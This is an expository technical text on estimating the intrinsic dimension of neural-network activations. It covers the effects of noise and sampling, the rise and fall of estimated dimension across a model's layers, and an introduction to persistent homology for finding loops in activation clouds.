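Small noise in each coordinate adds up when there are many coordinates. For example, if we add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every coordinate of points on a circle of radius 1 in a 100-dimensional space, the noise displaces two points relative to each other by about $0.001 \times \sqrt{2 \times 100} \approx 0.014$.

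With 100 points, the gaps along the circle average 0.06, about four times the displacement, so the circle looks roughly one-dimensional. TwoNN gives about 1.7, because some pairs happen to land close together, and Gride with the 4th and 8th neighbours gives about 1.0. With 100,000 points, TwoNN does much worse and gives more than 30, because the gaps shrink to 0.00006 and a point's nearest neighbours are now those with similar noise in all 100 coordinates.

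*Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) illustrates the same effect with a narrow strip in the plane. The number of points in a ball of radius $r$ grows as $r^2$ until the ball is as wide as the strip, and then as $r$. Both exponents correctly describe the strip, but at different scales.

A model run twice on the same text produces the same activations apart from rounding, so they contain no measurement noise. For a researcher who wants the dimension of one concept, the "noise" is everything else that varies between the inputs, and it can be large. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate would put two otherwise identical points about 0.9 apart, almost the radius of the circle. No choice of neighbours would then give a clear dimension estimate of 1.

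Principal component analysis would find this circle easily, because the variance is 0.5 in each of the circle's two directions and 0.0001 in every other direction. Linear methods compare directions one at a time, so the noise doesn't add up across directions as it does in a distance. Projecting the cloud onto its first ten principal components before estimating the dimension would cut the displacement from 0.9 to about 0.045, but it would also discard any structure outside those ten directions.

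### Looking for a plateau

The usual remedy is to plot the estimate against scale and look for a plateau, a range over which it stays constant. For the circle with 100,000 points and noise of 0.001, Gride would give approximately these values:

| Neighbours compared | Distance to the farther one | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 0.012 | over 30 |
| 128th and 256th | 0.016 | 7 |
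| 512th and 1,024th | 0.035 | 1.4 |
| 2,048th and 4,096th | 0.13 | 1.03 |
| 16,384th and 32,768th | 0.98 | 1.05 |
| 32,768th and 65,536th | 1.7 | 1.25 |

The plateau near 1 runs from distances of roughly 0.1 to 1. Noise dominates at shorter distances, while at longer ones the neighbourhoods wrap around the circle and the estimate rises again. A study that stopped at the 64th neighbour, a common limit in work on language models, would not reach the plateau.

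Plateaus can be harder to interpret in practice. Erba and colleagues tried their local method on a sheet rolled up in three dimensions. The estimate plateaued at the correct value of 2 around a point in the flatter outer part, but plateaued too high around a point in the tightly curved centre. Estimates from fewer than about 20 neighbours were unreliable everywhere. When they mixed points from a 20-dimensional cube and a 30-dimensional one, two plateaus appeared, at 20 and 30.

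Sometimes there is no plateau. Smith (1988), in *Intrinsic limits on dimension calculations*, derived a minimum sample size from two effects that narrow the plateau. The edges of the data distort the estimate at large scales, and at small scales there are too few pairs of points, with none below the smallest gap between points. If that gap is about as large as the distance to the edge, as in the 20-dimensional cube with 10,000 points, at least one of these effects distorts the estimate at every scale. Noise as large as the structure itself also eliminates the plateau.

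A flat line on the plot is also weaker evidence in high dimensions. Distance to the $k$-th neighbour grows as $k^{1/d}$, so the 64th neighbour is 64 times as far away as the 1st on a curve, but only 23 per cent farther away in 20 dimensions. Over such a narrow range of distances, we would expect the estimate to change little.

### Uneven density and repeated inputs

All these estimators infer dimension from how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance, so a change in density can look like a change in dimension. If points lie on a flat surface but their density falls off as $1/r$ with distance $r$ from some centre, the number of points within $r$ of that centre grows as $r^2/r = r$, and the surface looks one-dimensional there. This affects TwoNN less than Gride, which uses more distant neighbours.

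Language data are uneven because occurrences of the same word in context form a cluster of activations. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) studied these activations in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, each cut off at a noun, and varied how many different nouns appeared, from one noun 10,000 times to 10,000 nouns once each. They applied Gride to the activations of eight language models.

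Suppose each noun appears $m$ times and Gride compares the neighbours of order $k/2$ and $k$. If $k$ is smaller than $m$, both neighbours can be other occurrences of the same noun, and the estimate reflects how context changes one word. This starts to change at $k = m$. Once $k/2$ reaches $m$, both neighbours have to be occurrences of other nouns, and the estimate reflects the spread of the vocabulary. In Qwen3-8B, the estimates at six scales from 16 to 512 followed nearly the same curve when plotted against $k/m$, and rose where expected.

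The mix of words in a sample can reverse a finding. With ordinary text, nouns had a higher estimated dimension than prepositions in almost every layer of Qwen3-8B, but the sample contained over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each kind, 400 times each, prepositions had the higher estimate. With $m = 400$ and $k = 128$, the matched comparison measures variation within a word, whereas the original comparison mixed variation within and between words for nouns. Because the two comparisons measure different things, the reversal doesn't show that prepositions are more complex.

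Among sets where $k$ was below $m$, those with fewer nouns had higher estimates. Osman and colleagues conjecture that a larger cluster lets the estimator capture more of a word's contextual variation. Undersampling alone would also produce this pattern, since more points per cluster reduce the downward bias.

A few near-duplicates can greatly lower a dimension estimate. Suppose a cloud has dimension 20, so its log-ratios average 0.05, and 1 per cent of the points have a near-copy 1,000 times closer than the next neighbour. Each of these points contributes a log-ratio of 6.9, which raises the average to 0.119 and lowers the maximum-likelihood TwoNN estimate from 20 to 8.4. Discarding the largest tenth of the ratios, as Facco and colleagues did, protects against this. A near-copy can come from two prompts that differ by a space, or from the same prompt run in two different batches, where rounding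 may differ. Searching the text for repeats is therefore safer than looking for exactly equal activations.

Removing duplicates can change what a dimension estimate describes. At the embedding layer of a model like Llama, the vectors don't yet include any context, so every prompt ending in the same token has the same last-token vector. Keeping one copy of each vector discards how often each token occurs, so the estimate describes the vocabulary rather than the text.

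### Large coordinates and preprocessing

In many language models, a few coordinates of the activation take much larger values than the rest. Their effect on a dimension estimate depends on how much they vary. A coordinate that equals 500 on every input has no effect on distances, because it cancels when one point is subtracted from another. But if one coordinate has a standard deviation of 50 and the other 4,095 have a standard deviation of 0.5, that one coordinate contributes 71 per cent of the average squared distance. The participation ratio is then about 2, even if all 4,096 coordinates are independent.

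A sparse sample distorts nearest-neighbour estimates too. In the earlier box, 100 units long and 1 unit wide and high, TwoNN gives 3 if points fill it densely. With only 20 points, the gaps along the box average 5 units, so its width and height hardly affect the distances and the estimate is close to 1.

Centring, which subtracts the average activation from every point, doesn't change the distances between points, so TwoNN, Gride and the maximum-likelihood estimator return the same number with or without it. It does change cosine similarity and linear measures. Schulte and Rügamer found an average cosine similarity of around 0.8 between different prompts in Pythia, which suggests that most of each activation is a component shared by all of them. If those activations have equal length, a participation ratio computed without centring can't exceed $1/0.8^2 \approx 1.6$, regardless of the remaining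 structure.

Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which stops a few large coordinates from dominating but enlarges the ones that hardly vary. Suppose the noisy circle in 100 dimensions lies along the first two coordinates. The other 98 contain only noise of 0.001, and standardising makes each of them vary as much as the circle does. The circle can then no longer be detected from nearest neighbours. If the circle is instead spread evenly over all 100 coordinates, standardising changes almost nothing. The estimate therefore depends on the choice of axes, even though the dimension of a set does not.

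Standardising stretches or shrinks each axis, which in theory can't change the intrinsic dimension. If it changes an estimate substantially, the finite sample or the noise has distorted at least one of the two estimates. Reporting both takes little extra work and shows how much the estimate depends on scaling.

Normalisation layers inside a model also rescale activations. They divide each activation by its own size, which, unlike rescaling the whole cloud, changes which activations are neighbours. Schulte and Rügamer left the last layer out of most of their plots because the final normalisation alters it so much. Activation lengths in that layer rose sharply in Llama and Mistral and fell in Pythia. Anyone reporting an estimate for the last layer therefore needs to specify whether it comes from before or after the final normalisation.

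### Testing whether tokens lie on a manifold

Robinson and colleagues tested whether it is reasonable at all to model token embeddings as a single smooth set. These embeddings are the fixed vectors that a language model looks up for each token before processing any text, so they are different from activations.

Some smooth curve fits any finite sample, so the test has to limit how sharply the set can bend. Binnie and colleagues recommend setting a minimum reach, where the reach is the largest distance from the set within which every point has a unique closest point on the set. A circle's reach is its radius. The null hypothesis for each token is that the surrounding tokens lie on a smooth set with at least the minimum reach. If so, the number of tokens within distance $r$ should follow a straight line on a log-log plot, with a slope equal to the dimension. The test rejects the manifold hypothesis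 at that token if the slope changes significantly, at a threshold of $p = 0.001$.

A thin strip would fail this test, although it is regular. Robinson and colleagues therefore added a weaker "fibre bundle" hypothesis, which allows extra dimensions at short distances, as noise would produce. The slope can then fall as $r$ grows, and the hypothesis is rejected only if the slope increases significantly.

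| Model | Tokens | Reject manifold | Reject fibre bundle (smaller / larger radius) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 |

The rejections cover between 0.10 and 0.14 per cent of each vocabulary. Without a correction for the number of tests, a threshold of 0.001 would produce about 50, 32, 32 and 50 false rejections, and the actual counts are not far above that. The paper states that its minimum p-values account for multiple testing. Even if they didn't, multiplying each of the smallest ones, which range from $5 \times 10^{-9}$ to $3 \times 10^{-7}$, by the number of tokens in its model would still give about 0.01 or less. This is good evidence that each table has an irregularity somewhere, but the evidence that irregularities are common is much weaker.

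The paper's other argument is that the estimated dimension varies a lot between tokens. In Mistral7B, the small-radius estimates have a median of 48, with a quarter below 9 and a quarter above 220. This would rule out a single manifold if the estimates were accurate. But the Eckmann–Ruelle limit for 32,016 points is about 9 dimensions, so much of the variation could come from sparse sampling. In Llemma7B, all three quartiles are 4,096, the number of coordinates, which looks like a failure of the estimate.

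A rejection means that, near that token, the set either has a singularity, such as a sharp tip or a pinch, or bends more tightly than the assumed reach allows. The test doesn't distinguish between the two. Robinson and colleagues chose the reach by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens, so the set could still be smooth, with a smaller reach than they assumed. The 99.9 per cent of tokens without a rejection don't support the manifold hypothesis either, because failing to reject is uninformative.

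They also predict that prompts containing the irregular tokens will get less stable responses. They support this with a theorem giving conditions under which singularities carry through to a model's output, and leave the experiments to future work. Some of the tokens for which the test rejects a fibre bundle, such as "affect" and "monitor", have several meanings or grammatical roles, which fits an earlier suggestion that words with multiple meanings create singularities. But the list is short and many of its tokens are word fragments like "rodu" and "ney", so the pattern needs a proper comparison with ordinary tokens.

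## Why does the estimated dimension rise and fall across a network's layers?

Researchers often estimate the intrinsic dimension of a network's activations at every layer. In most trained networks, the estimate rises through the early layers, peaks, and then falls. Several teams have taken the peak as a sign that the network is extracting the meaning of its input. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the true dimension can't rise from one layer to the next, so the estimates must reflect something else.

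### The hump in image networks and early transformers

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) reported the hump for image classifiers in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*. Schulte and Rügamer repeated the analysis by applying TwoNN to pretrained convolutional networks such as AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, which slide small filters across an image. They averaged the results over the seven largest ImageNet categories, using 500 photographs from each. The estimates were orders of magnitude below the number of coordinates, which is between 400,000 and 800,000 in the intermediate layers of VGG-16.

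With only 500 points per set, the estimators greatly underestimate high dimensions, so the heights of these peaks are unreliable. For evenly spread data, though, this bias flattens peaks rather than creating them.

Ansuini and colleagues thought the hump reflects learning, partly because it was absent from untrained networks and from networks trained on randomised labels. The comparison with randomised labels is more convincing, because those networks were also trained on images but had no real categories to learn. Networks with lower estimates at the last hidden layer were also more accurate on new images. Linear measures, such as those based on principal component analysis, did not show these results. The team concluded that networks that generalise well turn their data into low-dimensional sets that aren't necessarily flat.

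Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues extended the analysis to transformers, the architecture behind most language models, in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023). In models trained on protein sequences, the estimate peaked within the first third of the network, fell to a plateau, and rose again at the end. Larger models had higher peaks, but the plateau was nearly the same in all the models, whose activations had from 480 to 2,560 coordinates. This suggests that the plateau depends more on the proteins than on the size of the model. In an image transformer, iGPT-S, the estimate had a hump like the one in convolutional networks, peaking at around 25.

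### A phase of abstraction in language models?

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, studied five language models with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per activation. They took 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three collections of text, split each 50,000 into five sets of 10,000, and used Gride to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the last-token activations. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, the peak in estimated dimension began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had a second peak near the end, which was lower than the first except in OLMo.

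The team then shuffled the tokens of each collection before cutting it into sequences, and the estimate stayed low in every layer. Shuffling preserves how often each token occurs, so a difference in the mix of final words can't explain the result. The hump also developed during training. Across successive Pythia checkpoints, the estimates grew and the profile became more peaked.

To find out what changes at the peak, Cheng and colleagues compared the neighbours of each activation at different layers. For every prompt $i$, they found its nearest neighbour in layer $A$ and looked up where that neighbour ranks among the neighbours of $i$ in layer $B$. The "information imbalance" is the average of these ranks, scaled by the number of prompts $N$:

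$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r^{B}_{i,\,\mathrm{nn}_A(i)}$$

The imbalance from $A$ to $B$ is close to 0 if nearest neighbours in $A$ are also near each other in $B$. If the ranks in $B$ are random, they average about $N/2$ and the imbalance is about 1. The imbalance from the peak layers to the first layer was high, so prompts that were close together at the peak were often far apart in the first layer.

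The peak also roughly marked where small classifiers went from doing poorly on tests of syntax and meaning to doing fairly well. Activations from the peak layers of different models predicted each other. Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak as a phase in which the model forms its first full abstract description of the text. Valeriani and colleagues had instead placed the processing of meaning in the low-dimensional layers after the peak. Cheng and colleagues also report that models with an earlier peak were better at predicting text, but five models is a small sample for such a claim.

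Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, used activations from each layer to predict people's brain responses to language. A layer's estimated dimension corresponded strongly to how well it predicted those responses. Cheng and Antonello give initial evidence that this relationship comes mainly from the way models compose meanings, and less from next-word prediction.

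These results make it likely that the hump in dimension depends on learned processing of coherent text. They are weaker evidence that abstraction consists of having a high dimension, because many other properties of the activations change in the same layers.

### Newer studies of the same pattern

Joshi and colleagues looked for a link between the hump and the point at which a model's answer settles. They gave their 28 models multiple-choice questions and recorded two vectors per layer at the last token. The first was the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results. Most studies use it as the activation. The second was the output of the MLP, the component that makes the last addition in each layer. The hump was clear in the MLP outputs, while the estimated dimension of the residual stream changed more smoothly and more nearly in one direction.

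They also multiplied each layer's residual stream by the matrix the model uses at the end to score possible next tokens, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. On science questions from the MMLU benchmark, accuracy rose most sharply after the peak in dimension. On COPA, a test of causal reasoning, accuracy rose as the estimate fell from its peak. But on arithmetic, the larger Pythia models' accuracy began to rise just after the estimate reached a low point. The peak is therefore not a general marker of when a model decides on its answer, and the team describes its evidence as correlational.

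Joshi and colleagues could not confirm that a low final dimension predicts accuracy. Within the LLaMA family, final dimension and accuracy were negatively correlated, but the strength of the correlation varied a lot between datasets. The correlation disappeared when they kept only the models that beat the baseline.

Osman and colleagues tested whether the hump depends on the mix of words by using sets of prompts with controlled final nouns. In Qwen3-8B, the estimated dimension peaked in the middle layers both when an activation's neighbours were other occurrences of the same noun and when they were different nouns. The peak also appeared at fixed neighbour orders from 16 to 512, so neither the mix of words nor a particular choice of scale explains it.

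They also found a rise that they attribute to their method. In sets where each noun occurs about as many times as the order of the farther neighbour, same-noun activations form separate groups in the early layers but mix later. In the most varied sets, the share of same-noun neighbours drops to between 0.2 and 0.4. The estimate then shifts from measuring variation within words to measuring variation between them, and a second, sharper peak appears. The late peak that Cheng and colleagues found might have the same cause, but checking this would require more controlled sets, because their text contained words of many frequencies.

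In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) found that the estimated dimension rises and then falls across the layers of six smaller models. The estimates used about 1,800 activations per layer, taken from every token position in a sample of Wikipedia passages.

| Model | Coordinates | TwoNN, peak | Maximum likelihood, peak | Maximum likelihood, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
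| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

The peak TwoNN estimate is between 19 and 22 in all six models, although the number of coordinates varies from 768 to 2,048. The small samples may explain part of this agreement, because they cause TwoNN to underestimate higher dimensions more, which narrows the differences between models.

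Mabrok interprets the changing estimates as support for a theory in which the activations at each layer form a smooth manifold. But the theory defines the map from one layer's manifold to the next as a diffeomorphism, a smooth map with a smooth inverse. Diffeomorphisms preserve dimension, so under this definition the dimension cannot rise or fall from layer to layer.

### The argument that the dimension cannot rise

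Schulte and Rügamer need much less than a smooth inverse for their theorem. Their first premise is that the layers of a network are Lipschitz maps. A map $f$ is Lipschitz if there is a constant $L$ such that

$$\lVert f(x) - f(y)\rVert \le L\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

for all $x$ and $y$. It can stretch distances, but never by more than a factor of $L$. Linear and convolutional layers, ReLU, pooling, normalisation and residual additions all meet this condition, and so does any combination of them.

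The first premise has exceptions, but they don't matter in practice. Standard self-attention, the operation that moves information between token positions, is not Lipschitz if its inputs can be arbitrarily large, but it is on any bounded set. Some networks send each input only to the highest-scoring of several components, and this selection makes sudden jumps. The jumps can cut a set into pieces, but the map is still Lipschitz within each piece, so no piece gains dimensions.

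The second premise is that the pointwise dimension can't increase under a Lipschitz map. To see why, take a ball of radius $\rho$ around a point $x$. The map sends everything in the ball to within $L\rho$ of $f(x)$, so the ball of radius $r = L\rho$ around $f(x)$ holds at least as much of the probability. If the original ball holds about $\rho^d$, the new one holds at least $(r/L)^d$. Writing $\nu(r)$ for the probability in the new ball, this gives

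$$\frac{\log \nu(r)}{\log r} \;\le\; d\left(1 + \frac{\log L}{\log (1/r)}\right)$$

for small $r$. As $r$ goes to zero, the second term in the bracket vanishes and the dimension at $f(x)$ is at most $d$. The Hausdorff dimension has the same property. The result also holds if the data lie on several separate manifolds, because the argument deals with one point at a time.

The third premise is the observation that the estimates rose in the early layers of the networks that Schulte and Rügamer tested. They still rose when the team analysed each image category separately in ResNet-34, so mixing categories could not have caused that rise.

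Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates don't track the true dimension. Even if the estimates are treated as lower bounds, their pattern across layers is unreliable, because the bias is inconsistent enough to make a flat or falling curve rise. They therefore propose, as a minimum requirement for future estimators, that the estimates should not increase from layer to layer.

The theorem adds little for language models, whose exact dimension is zero because they have only countably many possible prompts. The pointwise dimension is zero because each activation that a sample can contain has some positive probability $c$, so a ball of any radius $r$ around it has probability at least $c$, and $\log c / \log r$ goes to zero as $r$ does. The theorem is trivially true because the dimension is zero at every layer, and any estimate above zero is wrong whether it rises, falls or stays flat.

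Schulte and Rügamer exempt images because light varies continuously and pixels only approximate it, whereas nothing meaningful lies between two tokens. But the network processes the stored image, which also has only finitely many possible values. If we allow an idealised smooth set for images, it is hard to rule out a similar one for text at scales much larger than the gaps between possible activations.

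### Stretching can raise the estimate

The theorem describes the limit of zero radius, but the estimators measure dimension at the scale of the distances between neighbouring points. This difference matters a lot when a layer stretches some directions more than others.

Suppose 100 random points lie on a flat strip of length 1 and width 0.001. The gaps along its length average 0.01, ten times the width, so the points look like points on a line and TwoNN gives an estimate close to 1. If a layer then multiplies the width by 1,000, the strip becomes a square and the same 100 points give an estimate close to 2. The estimate roughly doubles even though the layer is Lipschitz with $L = 1{,}000$ and the true dimension is 2 before and after, as the theorem requires.

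The inequality in the proof allows this. With $L = 1{,}000$ and $r = 0.01$, the bracket equals 2.5, so the bound is two and a half times the original dimension $d$. The bound comes within 10 per cent of $d$ only if the radius shrinks to $10^{-30}$, far below the spacing of any real sample.

Schulte and Rügamer are right that an estimate like this doesn't track the zero-radius dimension, but it is still informative. At the resolution of the sample, the points varied along one dimension before the layer and two after it, and TwoNN detected the change. Cheng and colleagues also state that the dimension of almost any real system depends on the scale, and they choose their neighbour orders for that reason. The disagreement is partly about which quantity should be called "intrinsic dimension".

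An appendix to *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) contains a similar argument, published before the theorem. Multiplying one coordinate of a manifold by a large factor makes the measured dimension 1, whatever the true dimension is. If a network then shrinks that coordinate, the estimate can rise, especially near the input. In photographs, overall brightness might be such a coordinate. On the synthetic data in that paper, the estimate in deep convolutional networks fell steadily with depth. Osman and colleagues cite the objection by Schulte and Rügamer but do not respond to the theorem.

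The strip shows that stretching could produce a hump in a Lipschitz network, but not that it does so in real networks. A researcher could test whether it does by computing how much each layer stretches small changes in different directions and checking whether the directions that were too thin to detect are the ones that grow.

### Recording one position can raise the true dimension

In transformers, the true dimension of the recorded activations can increase from one layer to the next. The theorem applies when the activations at one layer depend only on those recorded at the previous layer. A convolutional network meets this condition if the researcher records the whole layer. But a language model's last-token activation also depends on earlier positions, through attention.

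Suppose every prompt has two tokens whose embeddings are single numbers $a$ and $b$ that vary continuously and independently. Before the first layer, the last position holds $(b, 0)$, so its cloud is one-dimensional. If the first layer copies $a$ into the empty coordinate, the last position holds $(b, a)$ and its cloud is two-dimensional. Copying is a Lipschitz map, and the two positions together have dimension 2 both before and after, consistent with the theorem. But the studies of language models keep only the last position, so the dimension they estimate can rise.

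The same is true of the vision transformers in Schulte and Rügamer's experiments. They recorded a summary position whose starting vector is the same for every image. Identical points have dimension zero, so any variation at later layers can only raise the dimension. The MLP outputs that Joshi and colleagues recorded are another case, since each output is added to the residual stream and doesn't depend only on the previous MLP output. One MLP could add the same vector for every prompt, and the next could add one that varies.

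In all these cases, the theorem implies only that the dimension at a layer can't exceed that of the complete input. An early rise in a language model is therefore unsurprising, because the last position starts with information about one token and gathers information about the rest of the prompt. The estimates conflict most clearly with the theorem in convolutional networks, where researchers recorded whole layers. Stretching remains a possible explanation for those results.

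### Neighbour distances and the spread of variance

Schulte and Rügamer also looked for what drives the estimates in practice, using their last-token activations from 10,000 prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. The average distances to the 1st through 64th nearest neighbours grew through the layers. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, so their ratios shrank towards 1 and the estimates rose. In later layers, the distances to farther neighbours grew slightly faster, and the estimates fell a little.

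The distances must grow by similar amounts to raise the estimate, because multiplying them all by the same factor leaves it unchanged. If the two nearest neighbours of a typical point lie at distances of 1.0 and 1.1, the log of their ratio corresponds to a dimension of 10.5. Adding 1 to both distances reduces the ratio to 1.05 and raises the dimension to 20.5.

Schulte and Rügamer considered several causes for the rise and fall. The number of coordinates is 4,096 in every layer of the language models, so it can't explain a change between layers. The average cosine similarity between prompts also hardly changed. The activations did get longer as the neighbour distances grew, and Schulte and Rügamer suggest that a model moves each prompt to a different area of the space as it adds context. But length alone can't explain the change in the estimates, because a uniform expansion doesn't change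 the ratios between neighbour distances. In the convolutional networks, the activations mostly got shorter with depth, and the estimates still rose and then fell.

What matters is therefore whether the expansion adds variation in new directions. To measure this, they used the von Neumann entropy of the activations, computed from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the centred data:

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

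Each $p_i$ is the share of the variance along one principal component. If $m$ components share the variance equally, $S = \log m$, which is 2.3 for ten components and 4.6 for a hundred. Like the participation ratio, the entropy is higher when the variance is spread over more linear directions.

The entropy rose strongly in the early layers and fell in the later ones, closely following the Gride curve. The team found a similar match in vision transformers and convolutional networks. They propose that the dimension estimates reflect how variance is spread across linear directions, and they recommend reporting entropy alongside the estimates.

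This is plausible, but the evidence is mainly that two plotted curves have similar shapes. Two quantities that rise and then fall will look alike even if they have different causes. Entropy also does not determine intrinsic dimension. The winding curve with equal amplitudes and the solid ball in six dimensions both have an entropy of $\log 6$, but their intrinsic dimensions are 1 and 6.

The result also seems to conflict with the finding of Ansuini and colleagues that linear measures don't show the hump in image networks. The difference may come from the choice of measure. Counting the components needed to reach a share of the variance leaves out the many small eigenvalues beyond the cut-off, which the entropy includes. Ansuini and colleagues also report that the pattern was absent from activations they had artificially linearised. If linearising kept each layer's eigenvalues, the spread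 of variance can't be the whole explanation, at least for those networks.

The same idea would be a good test for language models. For each layer, a researcher could generate random points from a normal distribution whose covariance has the same eigenvalues as that of the activations, then run Gride on both sets of points. If the estimates matched, the eigenvalues would be enough to explain the hump. If the estimates for the real activations were much lower, they would reflect structure that the entropy doesn't measure.

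### Which uses of a layer profile survive

Comparisons between layers are still informative if the inputs, the number of points and the order of the neighbours stay fixed. Osman and colleagues kept all three fixed. Cheng and colleagues chose the neighbour order separately for each model, text collection and layer by looking for a plateau, so part of a difference between two layers could come from a difference in scale, though they report that their estimates were robust to the choice. Even when the neighbour order is fixed, the distance to that neighbour grows from layer to layer, so the comparison is always relative to how densely the points lie at each layer.

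Comparisons between conditions at the same layer are safer. Ordinary text gives a higher estimate than shuffled text in the middle layers of a trained model, and this reflects a real difference in the activations, whatever the estimate measures. A practical detector doesn't need the true dimension either, because it only has to separate two groups on new examples. Osman and colleagues describe work by Tulchinskii and colleagues, who used dimension estimates to distinguish AI-written text from human writing, and by Yin and colleagues, who used them to detect false answers.

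The dimension of the whole cloud of activations rises if more concepts vary independently at a later layer, even if the model still represents each one as a circle. A rise in the estimate therefore doesn't show that the model represents any single concept in a more complex way.

The peak value is also not a count of the variables a model uses, though some arguments need such a count. Mabrok, for example, derives a lower bound on how much meaning a model loses when it has to express its internal state with a vocabulary of $N$ tokens. The bound falls as $N^{-2/k}$, where $k$ is the dimension of the manifold. Halving the bound takes about 1,000 times as many tokens if $k$ is 20, and about a million times as many if $k$ is 40. Estimating $k$ as 20 when it is really 40, which is quite possible with 1,800 points, would therefore understate the required increase about a thousandfold.

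## How does persistent homology find loops and holes in activations?

A circle and a line segment both have intrinsic dimension 1, so even a perfect dimension estimate can't distinguish them. Unlike the segment, the circle surrounds a hole, and bending or stretching the circle doesn't remove the hole unless the curve is torn or parts of it are glued together. A finite set of points has only gaps between points, not holes of this kind, so a researcher has to decide which gaps to close. Persistent homology closes them at every distance in turn and records which holes last.

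### From points to shapes

The Vietoris–Rips construction starts with a cloud of points and a threshold $\varepsilon$. It draws an edge between every two points that are at most $\varepsilon$ apart. Wherever three points all have edges to one another, it fills in the triangle between them, and it does the same for four points with a solid tetrahedron and for larger groups with higher-dimensional equivalents. The points, edges, triangles and other pieces are called simplices, and together they form the Vietoris–Rips complex of the cloud at that threshold. The procedure uses only the distances between points, so it is the same in 3 dimensions and in 4,096. Raising the threshold can add simplices but never removes any, and the growing sequence of complexes is called the Vietoris–Rips filtration.

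Betti numbers count the holes in a complex. The number $\beta_0$ counts its separate pieces (components), $\beta_1$ counts unfilled loops, and $\beta_2$ counts enclosed voids, such as the inside of a hollow ball.

| Shape | $\beta_0$ | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc, or solid ball of any dimension | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two separate circles | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Hollow sphere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
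| Solid ring (a filled torus) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus (the surface only) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Betti numbers narrow down what a shape could be, but different shapes can have the same ones. A circle and a solid ring have the same Betti numbers, and so do balls of every dimension. If the software works modulo 2, which is the usual default, a torus also has the same Betti numbers as a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no inside. This confusion could arise in practice, because small patches of natural images lie on a surface with the topology of a Klein bottle, according to an early finding cited in *Topology of deep neural networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020).

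A computer finds Betti numbers by linear algebra. The boundary matrix $\partial_1$ has a row for every point and a column for every edge, with a 1 in the rows of the edge's two endpoints. Add up the columns of some edges that form a closed loop, counting modulo 2 so that $1+1=0$. Each point on the loop appears twice and the sum is zero. The number of independent loops is therefore the number of edges minus the rank of $\partial_1$. The next matrix, $\partial_2$, has a row for every edge and a column for every triangle, and its rank is the number of independent loops that triangles fill in. In general, if $n_k$ is the number of $k$-dimensional simplices, then

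$$\beta_k = n_k - \operatorname{rank}\partial_k - \operatorname{rank}\partial_{k+1},$$

where $\partial_0$ has rank zero.

### The barcode of seven points

Seven points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 are an idealised version of the weekday circles that Engels and colleagues found. The distance between two points $k$ steps apart is $2\sin(\pi k/7)$, so the only distances are 0.868 between neighbours, 1.564 at two steps and 1.950 at three.

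| Threshold | Edges | Triangles | Rank of $\partial_1$ | Rank of $\partial_2$ | $\beta_0$ | $\beta_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.868 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.868 to 1.564 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.564 to 1.950 | 14 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.950 and above | 21 | 35 | 6 | 15 | 1 | 0 |

At 0.868, edges join the seven separate points into one component and form a loop. The seven triangles that enter at 1.564 form a band around the centre and leave the hole open. The loop fills in only when a triangle surrounds the centre, and the smallest triangle that does so has a longest side of 1.950.

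Betti numbers at separate thresholds don't show whether the loop at 1.6 is the same as the one at 0.9. To follow each hole, the algorithm puts all the simplices into one boundary matrix, in the order they enter. It then works through the columns from left to right, adding earlier columns to later ones, until no two non-zero columns have their lowest 1 in the same row. If a column ends up zero, its simplex creates a hole (or, for a point, a component). If a column's lowest 1 is in row $i$, its simplex removes what simplex $i$ created. For the seven points, six of the first seven edges each merge two components. The remaining edge's column becomes zero, so this edge creates the loop, and a triangle that enters at 1.950 removes it.

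Persistent homology outputs a birth and a death for each feature. A barcode shows each feature as a horizontal bar from its birth to its death. A persistence diagram shows it as a point, with birth on one axis and death on the other, so long-lived features lie far from the diagonal. The barcode of the seven weekday points has six component bars from 0 to 0.868, one component bar that never ends, and one loop bar from 0.868 to 1.950. With twelve points, as for the months, the loop bar would run from 0.518 to 1.732. Multiplying all the activations by ten makes every bar ten times longer but doesn't change the ratio of death to birth, so the ratio, which is 2.25 for the weekday loop, is easier to compare between models.

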